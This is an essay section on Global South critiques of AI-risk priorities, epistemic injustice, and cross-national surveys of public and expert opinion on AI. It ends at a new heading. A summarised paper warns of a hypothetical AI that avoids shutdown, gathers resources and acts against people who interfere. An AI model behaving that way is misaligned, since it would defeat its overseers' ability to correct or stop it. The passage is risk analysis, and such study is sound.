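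Inviting people from the Global South may also change very little. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) describes a "paradox of participation", in which an institution includes them in the right proportions without shifting the power to set the agenda, allocate money and make decisions. She wants representatives of southern countries to challenge exclusionary bodies, supply expertise on how risks work out locally, and propose other ways of governing AI, such as cooperation between their countries. On her view, an attendance list can reveal an exclusion but cannot show that anyone listened. Evidence of whether the agenda changed after the new members arrived would help.

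### Not believed

There is much less evidence that listeners disbelieve critics from the Global South once they speak. The signatories of the 2023 letter said their concerns "are presented as negligible", and reported harassment campaigns, lost professional and personal opportunities and, for some, exile. These are serious wrongs, but they don't all involve disbelief, since a government may drive a journalist into exile because people believe her.

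Png describes a stereotype that could lead experts to disbelieve people from the Global South, namely that the region is peripheral to AI and merely receives what others invent. She points out that workers there label the data, companies test systems on people there, and the minerals in the hardware often come from there. Nigeria has a national agency for AI and robotics research, and Nairobi, Lagos and Cape Town have clusters of technology companies. An expert who did not know this would be making an honest mistake if he assumed that a Nigerian colleague had little to contribute on advanced AI. If he learned it and still assumed the same thing, he would be prejudiced, like Solomon at university. Png doesn't measure how many experts hold the stereotype, and she also warns against idealising countries where many people still lack electricity or internet access.

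Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, extend the complaint beyond individual speakers. They argue that AI systems and laws exported from rich countries carry Western standards of what counts as knowledge, and that people elsewhere will find their own ways of reasoning too burdensome to keep using. They call this hermeneutical injustice. Their argument is mainly philosophical and concerns what unequal power is likely to do, so it gives a reason to look for cases but does not document them.

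### Outranked by extinction

Many critics accept that experts have heard of the harms they describe, but object to the priority those harms are given. Png lists several that she thinks the leading institutions neglect: monopolies over infrastructure and rules, harm to workers and miners in the supply chain, the testing of unfinished products on poorer populations, and commercial exploitation. Segun and colleagues fear that powerful states will focus on the technical side of safety and overlook social and economic effects to which Africa is more exposed.

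The account of the Cape Town seminar objects to talk of risks to an abstract "humanity", because what is safe for some people may not be safe for others. When a company diverts water to cool a data centre, a particular town goes short. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa said at the 2025 webinar that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some." At the Cape Town seminar, however, Jantina de Vries doubted that such concerns should be classed as safety issues. She suggested that if ethics becomes a branch of safety, people may treat political problems as technical ones or assume that preventing harm amounts to justice. So critics who agree that the present ranking is wrong may disagree about whether to widen the definition of safety or make their case on other grounds.

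After researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, warned in September 2026 of extinction, the magazine Africa Is a Country published a blunter version of the charge. Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, called the warnings "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepted that the researchers were sincere but argued that their warnings distract from damage AI is already doing and have not hurt the companies' valuations. Roy (2026) began *Apocalypse Now and Then* with a concern that rarely appears on lists of AI risks, the harm to language. The Indian novelist described teachers who could no longer trust their students' essays and publishers who inspected new writers like detectives, and feared that a society that loses its relationship with language will lose its coherence.

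The official lists of risks are broader than the charge suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment by a large international panel of scientists, groups risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, which include lost jobs and environmental damage. Segun and colleagues called the report the gold standard in the field and organised their own survey of African dangers under its three headings. The use of ChatGPT to influence Ghana's presidential election fits under malicious use, as do Ugandan activists' fears about police cameras. But a harm can appear on a list and still get little money or staff, and listing it doesn't resolve Orembo's complaint about what the international agenda measures.

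### Replies from within the Global South

Some researchers from the same countries think that the critics pay too little attention to advanced AI. Abungu and four co-authors made the fullest case in December 2024. They were writing about "highly capable AI", by which they meant systems that do economically valuable work at or above the human level and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They argued that such systems would do most damage where institutions are weak, conflict is frequent and economies depend on cheap labour. They described six dangers:

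- Companies that moved office work to poorer countries could automate it and bring it home. Robots might later do the same to manufacturing, which would remove the advantage of low wages.
- Autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start and more destructive. Poor countries need not build them, since foreign powers already send drones to the sides they favour, as several stand accused of doing in Sudan.
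- Governments could run surveillance cheaply and indefinitely, and could use machines against protesters when human soldiers might refuse to fire.
- Systems that know a great deal about their users could manipulate them. The co-authors expected this to work better where people trust technology more, and cited surveys that found high trust in developing countries.
- Models trained on Western text, and then adjusted to suit Western preferences, could entrench Western culture.
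- A system could learn goals that its developers did not intend. It might avoid being shut down, gather resources and act against people who interfered, with mass death or human extinction as possible results.

The co-authors also gave moral reasons for taking the last danger seriously. They argued that mass death in poor countries would be especially unjust if it came from a technology that mainly benefits rich ones. Extinction, they added, would violate a duty to care for future generations that many communities in the Global South recognise in their own traditions.

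These critics thought that national regulation would come too late and do too little. People can get round a ban on an online service, and the data centres may be in another country. They therefore wanted governments to act while companies were still developing the AI systems, by appointing specialists in highly capable AI and forming coalitions to pressure the companies and Western states.

Five of these dangers resemble harms the critics already complain about, but involve more powerful systems. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could therefore accept most of the argument. The co-authors cite many of the same papers as people elsewhere who warn of extinction. By the reasoning about repeated testimony, their agreement should change a reader's estimate of the probability only a little, though it shows that concern about extinction is not confined to people in rich countries. Their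 case also relies heavily on corruption, weak courts and low literacy, and Png would probably see in it some of the "deficit narratives" she warns against.

Abungu also co-wrote the African agenda that Segun led, so he has put his name to both the complaint about absence and the warning about extinction. The two positions are compatible. At the 2025 webinar, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI said he had prompted an AI agent to design toxic substances without safety guardrails. He said that someone could already be using such technology to design toxic agents that nobody is prepared for, and added, "I don't think we are taking this seriously enough". The Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), a notice for a public event, cites Hinton's remark that the risk of AI overriding human control is between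 1% and 99%. The organisers concluded that Africa had to be part of the debate about this danger, which other critics consider a distraction.

In India, Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, answered the kind of suspicion Seymour had voiced three days earlier. They noted that the public had split into people who thought AI might kill everyone, those who thought its makers were trying to fool everyone, and those who did not know. They proposed a fourth camp that accepts both the danger and the possibility of deceit. Their reasoning is sound because a company's interest in frightening people does not make its claims false.

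African opinion about AI is also divided in other ways. Africa Is a Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), by Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke, describes several competing pictures. The African Union's strategy presents AI as a way to leapfrog traditional industrialisation. Other accounts stress exposure to surveillance and bias, the extraction of data and labour, African states' control over their own technology, or the communal ethics known as Ubuntu. Nyamnjoh and Timcke find a weakness in each. For example, talk of leapfrogging hides debt and dependence, while talk of vulnerability can make Africa seem to need protection by others. A planner who wants more AI sooner and an activist who wants police cameras taken down may both say that the world ignores Africa, but they would want quite different things from an international body.

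### When governments make the charge

Governments also complain of exclusion. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, said in a joint statement that digital governance had a "legitimacy gap". They wanted the United Nations at the centre and a larger role for developing countries in its decisions. They promised to address "both immediate and long-term risks" and included a passage on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The danger they named there was that a few actors would control it and make other countries dependent on them, and they did not mention extinction.

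The leaders stood to gain from these demands. Many developing countries have more influence at the UN, where every state has a vote in the General Assembly, than at an invitation-only summit. The leaders also claimed a right to write their own rules within their borders, called for removing barriers to finance, and asked for access to AI technology and its critical components. They limited their guidelines to non-military uses, so the guidelines would not restrict their armies.

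China's president went further a year later in Shanghai, calling for help to the Global South to prevent "new historical injustice in AI" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also said that AI must always remain under human control, a concern he shares with many who warn of AI catastrophe. He announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, joint centres with the African Union, the Arab League and other groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. A new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had just been founded in Shanghai. These initiatives would bring China goodwill, customers for its technology and influence over standards. Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". If other states accepted that objection, it would weaken the case for American limits on sales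 of advanced chips to China.

These interests raise the question of whom each government speaks for, but they do not make the charge false. Abungu and his co-authors exclude China from their definition of the Global South. Segun and colleagues say the activities of China and the United States could undermine African control over AI, in what they call "something of a digital land grab". They mention a plan by the Chinese company Huawei to invest $430 million in African data centres. Png reports that observers describe Chinese investment in digital infrastructure both as neocolonialism and as a real alternative to Western domination.

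Citizens may also need a way to be heard when they disagree with their own governments. The signatories of the 2023 letter complained about governments that use technology to watch and oppress them. If the UN gave every state a larger role in assessing AI risk, a minister could describe police cameras as a public safety success while the activists who fear them had no part in the discussion.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

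Seymour says that warnings of extinction distract people from present damage, and Lajoie and Sridhar fear something similar. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

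One group of participants was assigned to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

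The extinction headlines did change minds about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these warnings also crowded out other worries, ratings of the immediate harms should have fallen. The changes were as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
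|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
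| Impact if they occurred | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value below 0.05 is conventionally considered statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, which is why the adjusted values matter. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is statistically significant after adjustment.

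The single fall had a p-value of 0.051, just missing the 5% threshold. Miller suggests that 6% would serve as well as 5%, so it would be a mistake to ignore the result for that reason alone. However, the fall did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

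These experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about present harms, at least in the short term. All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, so the experiments cannot show how people in Lagos or Dhaka would react, but many of the critics are worried about Western attention in particular. The more important limit is the choice of harms. The prominent ones were bias, misinformation and job losses, all of which an American might expect to meet at home. A participant could stay worried about fake videos without ever having thought about the people who mine minerals or label data for AI systems.

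Participants also did not have to trade one risk off against another in their ratings. They could give extinction and bias ten points each, whereas a minister who spends an hour on one cannot spend that hour on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

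To test the claim about institutions, a researcher would need budgets and agendas from before and after the warnings became prominent, and would have to compare amounts of money as well as shares. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, $8 million of it on present harms. If warnings of extinction attract a new donor who gives another $10 million for work on that danger alone, the share for present harms falls from 80% to 40%, but those projects lose no money and have not been crowded out. If the foundation instead keeps its budget at $10 million and moves $4 million from present harms to extinction, the share also falls to 40%, but work on present harms has been crowded out because it has lost half its money.

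## What do publics outside the West say about AI risk?

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments only on Americans and Britons, but pollsters have asked people in more than a hundred other countries what they think of AI. A common summary is that Westerners fear AI while people elsewhere are hopeful about it. Anyone who believes this could use it to discount warnings of catastrophe as a Western mood, and to discount critics who describe harm in the Global South as out of step with the people who live there.

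### The evidence for a worried West

Ipsos' yearly survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), found that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI and to feel excited about products that use it. For the 2025 round, Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries, mostly online, between 21 March and 4 April. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of these respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said AI products made them nervous. North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous.

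The British research firm Public First reported similar results in June 2026 from a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians.

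In September 2026 Gallup published poll results from 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern overall but that worry was high in Western countries. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup called this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

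Less than a week earlier, the Pew Research Center in Washington had published its own 37-country survey under a much gloomier headline, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). Like Gallup, Pew reported that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. The headlines probably differ because Gallup's was about feelings and Pew's was about jobs.

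### Where the pattern breaks

An earlier Pew survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025), gives figures for individual countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

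| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

Brazilians were almost as concerned as Americans, and Kenyans were slightly more concerned than Germans. South Koreans, who live in one of the richer countries surveyed, were the least concerned.

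The common summary, that Western publics are more concerned about AI, is still right on average. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 39% in the thirteen Western countries (those in Europe, plus the United States, Canada and Australia) and 29% in the other twelve. But the two groups overlap a great deal, with Western figures ranging from 29% to 50% and the others from 16% to 48%. People outside the West were also more likely to give no answer, and leaving out those who gave none narrows the gap from ten points to about seven.

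The largest survey found nearly the reverse. In 2021 Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries whether AI would "mostly help" or "mostly harm" people in their country over the next 20 years. Lloyd's Register Foundation, the British charity behind the survey, reported in *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) that 51% of East Africans expected mostly harm and 22% mostly help. The share expecting harm was 62% in Tanzania and 57% in both Kenya and Uganda. More people expected harm than help in every region of Africa. In contrast, 67% of Finns, 59% of Germans, 58% of Swedes and 56% of Chinese people expected mostly help. Americans were split, with 32% expecting help and 34% harm.

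The foundation suggested that people in countries that develop a technology expect to share in the wealth it creates, while people elsewhere buy it and bear the disruption. This explanation fits Kenya and South Korea but not the United States. The foundation offered religion as a partial explanation for the American result. Among Americans who said religion was important in their daily lives, 25% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of other Americans.

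Gallup did these interviews before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and East Africans may have changed their minds since. In 2026 the charity Restless Development and its academic partners surveyed people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, with Britain for comparison, as reported by the South African technology site Stuff. Tanzanians had been among the most fearful in 2021, but the young Tanzanians in this survey were among the most positive. However, the survey covered only 1,864 people across all the countries, and two-thirds of them used AI every day, so the results are weak evidence about Tanzanians in general.

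The Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI finds new Oxford study* describes an analysis of the 2019 World Risk Poll, which covered 142 countries. The researchers found more worry in the West than in the East, but North Americans and Latin Americans were the most sceptical of AI's benefits, so even this early evidence of a regional divide did not simply divide the West from the rest of the world.

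A country's average is a poor guide to what a particular person there thinks. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, collected at various dates between late 2022 and early 2026. Differences between countries accounted for only an estimated 5 to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes, and the rest was among people in the same country. Some national differences were still large. In the Philippines, 82% worried that machines and AI would take over many jobs within ten years, against 68% in the United States and 43% in Finland. Only seven of the 29 countries are outside the West, so a wider selection might show larger national differences.

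National averages hide some disagreements that matter to the critics. Norwegians, Danes and Swedes were among the most hopeful about AI in the World Risk Poll. But in all three countries, people who had experienced discrimination because of their race, nationality, skin colour or sex were at least ten percentage points more likely than others to expect mostly harm. The signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted policymakers to hear from people like these.

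### Hope, fear and priorities

A woman in São Paulo might expect AI to improve her son's schooling, believe it could one day kill everyone, and still want her government to deal with inflation first. These views are consistent, but a pollster would have to ask about each one separately to learn all three.

Brazilians were among the most concerned in Pew's 2025 survey and among the most optimistic in Public First's survey a year later. Opinion may have shifted, but the samples and questions also differed. Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life, while Public First asked whether it would make society better or worse. Someone can be uneasy about AI and still think it will do more good than harm.

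Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes trial interviews for a survey of more than 140 countries. The interviews took place in late 2025 with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. When asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many would not choose. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African proudly described ChatGPT as his company's fifteenth employee, but was also afraid, saying "This thing is gonna kill us." Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, about as many people said AI made them excited as said it made them nervous, and often the same people said both.

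Fear of catastrophe is the hardest of the three attitudes to compare. American pollsters ask about it directly. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The closest equivalent for the Global South is an August 2024 poll by The Elders, a group of former political leaders and other public figures founded by Nelson Mandela. *Existential threats*, their summary of the poll, lists samples of between 2,041 and 2,129 people in each of the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. These samples add up to 10,452, although The Elders give the total as 10,659. Across the five countries, 60% of respondents considered AI a significant threat.

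The Elders do not break that figure down by country, but the sample sizes imply a minimum for the four countries other than the United States combined. If the 60% is a simple share of the 10,452 people in the five samples, about 6,270 agreed. Even if all 2,058 Americans were among them, about 4,200 of the other 8,394 must have agreed too, which is about half. So concern about AI as a threat was not confined to Americans. Respondents may not have had extinction in mind, though. In the same poll, 81% worried about job losses and 80% feared AI-driven cyberattacks, and either could be a significant threat.

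Many people in Public First's survey said they feared that AI "takes control", which is closer to what people who warn of AI catastrophe have in mind, but GZERO Media does not say where those respondents lived. The Elders also collected results from earlier surveys, including one in which 79% of Chinese respondents thought AI development should pause, compared with 68% in France. If the questions were comparable, the Chinese public is among the most excited about AI and also more willing than the French to pause its development.

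Whether people see AI as a threat is a separate question from how much priority they give it. In The Elders' poll, fewer people called AI a significant threat than said so of climate change (76%) or pandemics (71%). But respondents could call all of them significant threats, so the poll does not show which they would deal with first. Public First came closer to measuring priorities by asking about people's top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included AI development, which put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, people chose between using AI to advance science and medicine and using regulation to protect industries that AI might disrupt. Worldwide, 58% chose science and medicine, but India and South Africa were among the few countries where people leaned towards regulation.

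The young people in the 2026 survey had priorities similar to the critics'. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve education. But the more they used it, the more they worried, above all about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. Worry about the environment and the treatment of AI workers also rose with use. Most saw AI safety as more a matter of governance than of engineering, and wanted governments to set the rules. A 25-year-old student in Zimbabwe complained that developers train AI tools on major languages, "unlike Shona". So people who are enthusiastic about AI can also share the complaints of Png and other critics.

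### What the surveys cannot show

The main surveys differ in whom they reached and how:

| Survey | When | Countries | People | How pollsters reached them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, Lloyd's Register Foundation | 2021 | 121 | 125,911 | Gallup's local interviewers; included people without internet access |
| The Elders | August 2024 | 5 | 10,659 | Not stated |
| United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) | November 2024 to January 2025 | 21 | 21,214 | Telephone; online in Germany and the United States |
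| Pew, Poushter and colleagues | January to June 2025 | 25 | 33,356 | Face to face in 10 countries, telephone in 13, panels in Australia and the United States |
| Ipsos, 2025 round | March and April 2025 | 30 | 23,216 | Mostly online |
| Public First, GZERO Media | Reported June 2026 | 15 | Over 18,000 | Not stated |

Online surveys miss people who are offline, and in poor countries that can be most of the population. In 2021 only 29% of East Africans and 31% of South Asians had used the internet in the previous month. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, 44% of people with internet access worldwide expected AI to mostly help, against 28% of people without access. If those percentages held in a country where 29% of people were online, an online poll would find that 44% expected AI to mostly help, but the true figure would be 33% (0.29 × 44 + 0.71 × 28).

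Surveys of AI use have a similar problem. Stanford HAI cites an online survey by the University of Melbourne in which more than 80% of employees in India and Nigeria used AI regularly at work, against about half in most of Europe and North America. By contrast, Microsoft estimates that only 15.4% of working-age people in the developing world used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 27.5% in developed countries, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The Melbourne figures cover only employees, which explains some of the difference, but Stanford HAI also warns that the Nigerians surveyed were disproportionately urban and well educated.

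Pew avoided the problem by interviewing people at home in ten of the twelve non-Western countries, all except Japan and South Korea. It used telephones or panels in every Western country, so the split in survey methods almost matches the split between Western and non-Western countries. People may admit to more or less worry when they are interviewed face to face, and nobody can tell how much of the ten-point gap this explains.

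A large sample doesn't remove these biases. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered countries with 63% of the world's population, using interviews in 36 languages. About 1,000 people took part in each country, which gives a margin of error from chance alone of roughly three percentage points. UNDP's *A matter of choice*, a later presentation, includes the pooled result that people expected AI to augment work more than replace it. But someone in rural Pakistan without a telephone had no chance of being in the sample, and interviewing ten times as many people with telephones would not have changed that.

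Many respondents also knew little about AI. Around half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan told Pew they had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. In both of those countries, fewer than half had heard even a little. This helps explain why a quarter of Indians gave no answer about their feelings, and it makes India's low level of concern hard to interpret. People won't necessarily become afraid as they learn more. The Japanese had heard the most of any public in the survey, and only 28% were mainly concerned.

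It is unfair to ignore everyone who has never used AI. Lau and Nugroho found that many non-users gave thoughtful answers, including one in India who explained that AI tools improve with more training data. Unfamiliarity with AI is a good reason to give less weight to people's forecasts about it, but a much weaker reason to discount what they say about their own lives or what their government should prioritize.

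Wording can also change the results. The 2021 World Risk Poll described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". In Gallup's trial interviews four years later, most people took AI to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them, so Gallup decided to define AI by naming common uses and tools familiar in each country. An East African who imagined a self-directed robot in 2021 and a Nigerian who thought of ChatGPT in 2026 were answering different questions. Comparing countries within one survey is safer. Finns and Tanzanians heard the same description of AI in 2021, apart from translation, so wording alone is unlikely to explain why only one group was hopeful.

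Few cross-national polls include a question about extinction, so it is hard to say whether people in Kenya or Brazil think extinction from AI is more or less likely than Americans do. Their hopes about AI's effects on education and jobs do not show how likely they think extinction is, since many people who warn of catastrophe also expect great benefits from AI if disaster is avoided.

### Experts and publics

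It is tempting to set Western experts who warn of extinction against ordinary people in poorer countries who welcome AI, and to conclude that the West is afraid. But these groups differ in two ways, in where they live and in whether they work on AI. Separating the two requires four groups:

| | AI experts | General public |
|---|---|---|
| **West** | Good data, much of it from the United States | Good data on benefits, jobs and general concern; some on extinction |
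| **Elsewhere** | Very little data, apart from those who answer international surveys of AI researchers | Fair data on benefits, jobs and general concern; hardly any on extinction |

Each column compares people in different regions who have a similar relationship to AI, and each row compares experts with the public around them. The tempting comparison, between the top left and bottom right cells, mixes regional differences with differences between experts and the public.

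Experts and the public can differ greatly in their views of AI. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of the experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. Both gaps are about 50 points, within a single country. When Pew asked about concern over AI in 2025, Americans and South Koreans, the two publics furthest apart, differed by 34 points. The questions differ, but the size of the gaps suggests that expertise can matter at least as much as nationality.

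Comparing one country's public with another country's experts can even get the direction of the difference wrong. In the same survey, 39% of the American experts and 64% of the American public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Suppose 50% of Kenyans gave that answer. They would look 11 points more pessimistic than the American experts but 14 points more optimistic than the American public. The comparison with the American public is the better guide to how Kenyans and Americans differ, because neither group was chosen for its expertise in AI.

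Critics complain that Western experts set the list of risks, and the views of AI experts outside the West matter most for judging that complaint. If AI researchers in Nairobi, Lagos and São Paulo rank the dangers much as American researchers do, inviting more of them onto a panel would change its membership more than its conclusions. If they instead rank the dangers as the people around them do, their absence probably distorts the list. Darlington Akogo and Cecil Abungu are both in this group and take extreme risks seriously, but two people who chose to speak publicly may not be typical of African AI specialists.

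## Who produces the assessments, and who is missing?

Anyone who wants to know how dangerous AI might become will probably turn to surveys of AI researchers, the International AI Safety Report or, since July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel. Very few of the people behind the surveys and the Safety Report work in Africa or Latin America. The UN panel is much more balanced, but it has to rely on research mostly from rich countries.

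### Distributive epistemic injustice

An unfair distribution of education, research capacity, information or chances to contribute to knowledge is a distributive epistemic injustice. Fricker set this kind aside at the start of her 2007 book because she saw "nothing very distinctively epistemic" about it. She argued that education and information could be distributed unfairly, just as housing or health care could. McGlynn reports that David Coady criticised this reasoning in 2010 and that Fricker later conceded the point. Fricker now distinguishes distributive from discriminatory epistemic injustice, and counts testimonial and hermeneutical injustice as discriminatory.

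Many philosophers think that people should assert only what they know or can justify. McGlynn also explains that, if they are right, someone whom society has unfairly kept from learning about a subject loses the standing to make claims about it.

A distributive injustice can therefore give hearers a good reason for doubt. Suppose a researcher in Kampala has never had enough computing power to train a large model. A hearer who gives her views on training less weight for that reason is judging her competence fairly and does her no testimonial injustice. But she has still lost influence because of an unfair distribution, and she would not regain it even if every hearer gave up their prejudices.

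Training alone would not solve her problem either. *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice* emphasizes contributing to shared knowledge as much as drawing from it, and having the chance to use an ability as much as acquiring it. A well-trained researcher who cannot get a visa for the main conferences has the ability to contribute but few chances to use it.

### The same imbalance in AI ethics

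Abdullah Hasan Safir, a doctoral student at Cambridge, and his colleagues used the concept of distributive epistemic injustice to study AI ethics. They presented the results in 2025 at FAccT, a leading conference in the field. According to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025), they analysed nearly 6,000 publications from 1960 to 2024. They examined how much research institutions produced, who collaborated with whom, and which works researchers cited together. When researchers often cite the same works together, it is a sign that they treat those works as the core of a field.

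Of the top 50 institutions, 44 were in Europe or North America, four in Australia and two in Asia. None were in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, or the Middle East and North Africa. The 44 included universities, the research arms of companies such as Microsoft and IBM, and public bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute. Safir and his colleagues argue that experts in the Global North legitimise their own expertise by citing and collaborating with one another, and that their institutions then shape how people everywhere understand ethical AI.

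A top-50 list can exaggerate this kind of concentration. If an institution needed 20 papers to get onto the list, ten universities with 40 papers each would appear and a hundred universities with four each would not, although both groups had published 400 papers. The list also counts papers by a Nigerian professor in Toronto as Canadian. Still, it is hard to explain the absence of three regions by these effects alone.

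Safir's results suggest that AI ethics has much the same imbalance, although critics of catastrophe research often see it as the field that takes present harms seriously. If so, moving money from extinction research to AI ethics would not necessarily give people in Lagos or Lima more of a say. Mdhlane and Masisi (2026) similarly complain in *From epistemic injustice to epistemic justice* that companies, standards bodies and northern research institutions dominate AI governance.

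### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. The survey was still a standard point of comparison in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* posed one of the survey's questions to 241 AI models and compared their answers with those of 1,321 human respondents.

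Drawing the sample from leading venues ensures that respondents know the technology, but few people in some regions publish there. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, shows how far an AI researcher's home can be from where they grew up:

| Region | Researchers living there | Researchers originally from there |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 45.2% | 15.2% |
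| Europe | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| Asia | 18.1% | 49.3% |
| Oceania | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| South America | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Africa | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Caribbean | 0.2% | 0% |

About 540 researchers answered these questions. Half came from Asia, so the group was not mainly Western by origin, although most of them lived in the West. Only one lived in Africa and five in South America.

Women are also scarce. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers contacted all 2,652 authors at two major conferences held in 2018. Men made up 91% of those who replied and 89% of those who did not, so the imbalance came almost entirely from the field rather than from who chose to answer.

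Forecasts have varied by region. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that Asian respondents to a 2016 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, and North Americans in 74. Neither seniority nor citation counts predicted people's answers. The gap had narrowed by 2023, when Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected this milestone 11 years earlier than everyone else. Question wording mattered more. Respondents who gave a probability for each of several years implied a date 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each of several probabilities implied 17.

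A simple formula shows how much the make-up of a survey can affect its average:

change in average = change in a group's share × gap between that group and everyone else

Raising the Asian share from 20% to 50% would bring the average date forward by about 13 years (0.3 × 44) if the gap were 44 years, as in 2016, and by about three years if it were 11.

These figures concern when powerful AI will arrive, and people who expect it soon need not expect a disaster. But the same formula applies to estimates of catastrophe. Suppose African researchers put the chance of extinction at 2% and everyone else put it at 10%. Raising the African share from almost nothing to 20% would lower the average from 10% to 8.4%. If African researchers instead put it at 18%, the average would rise to 11.6%. A survey with one respondent living in Africa cannot show which case is closer to the truth, or whether there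 is any gap at all.

### The Safety Report and the summits

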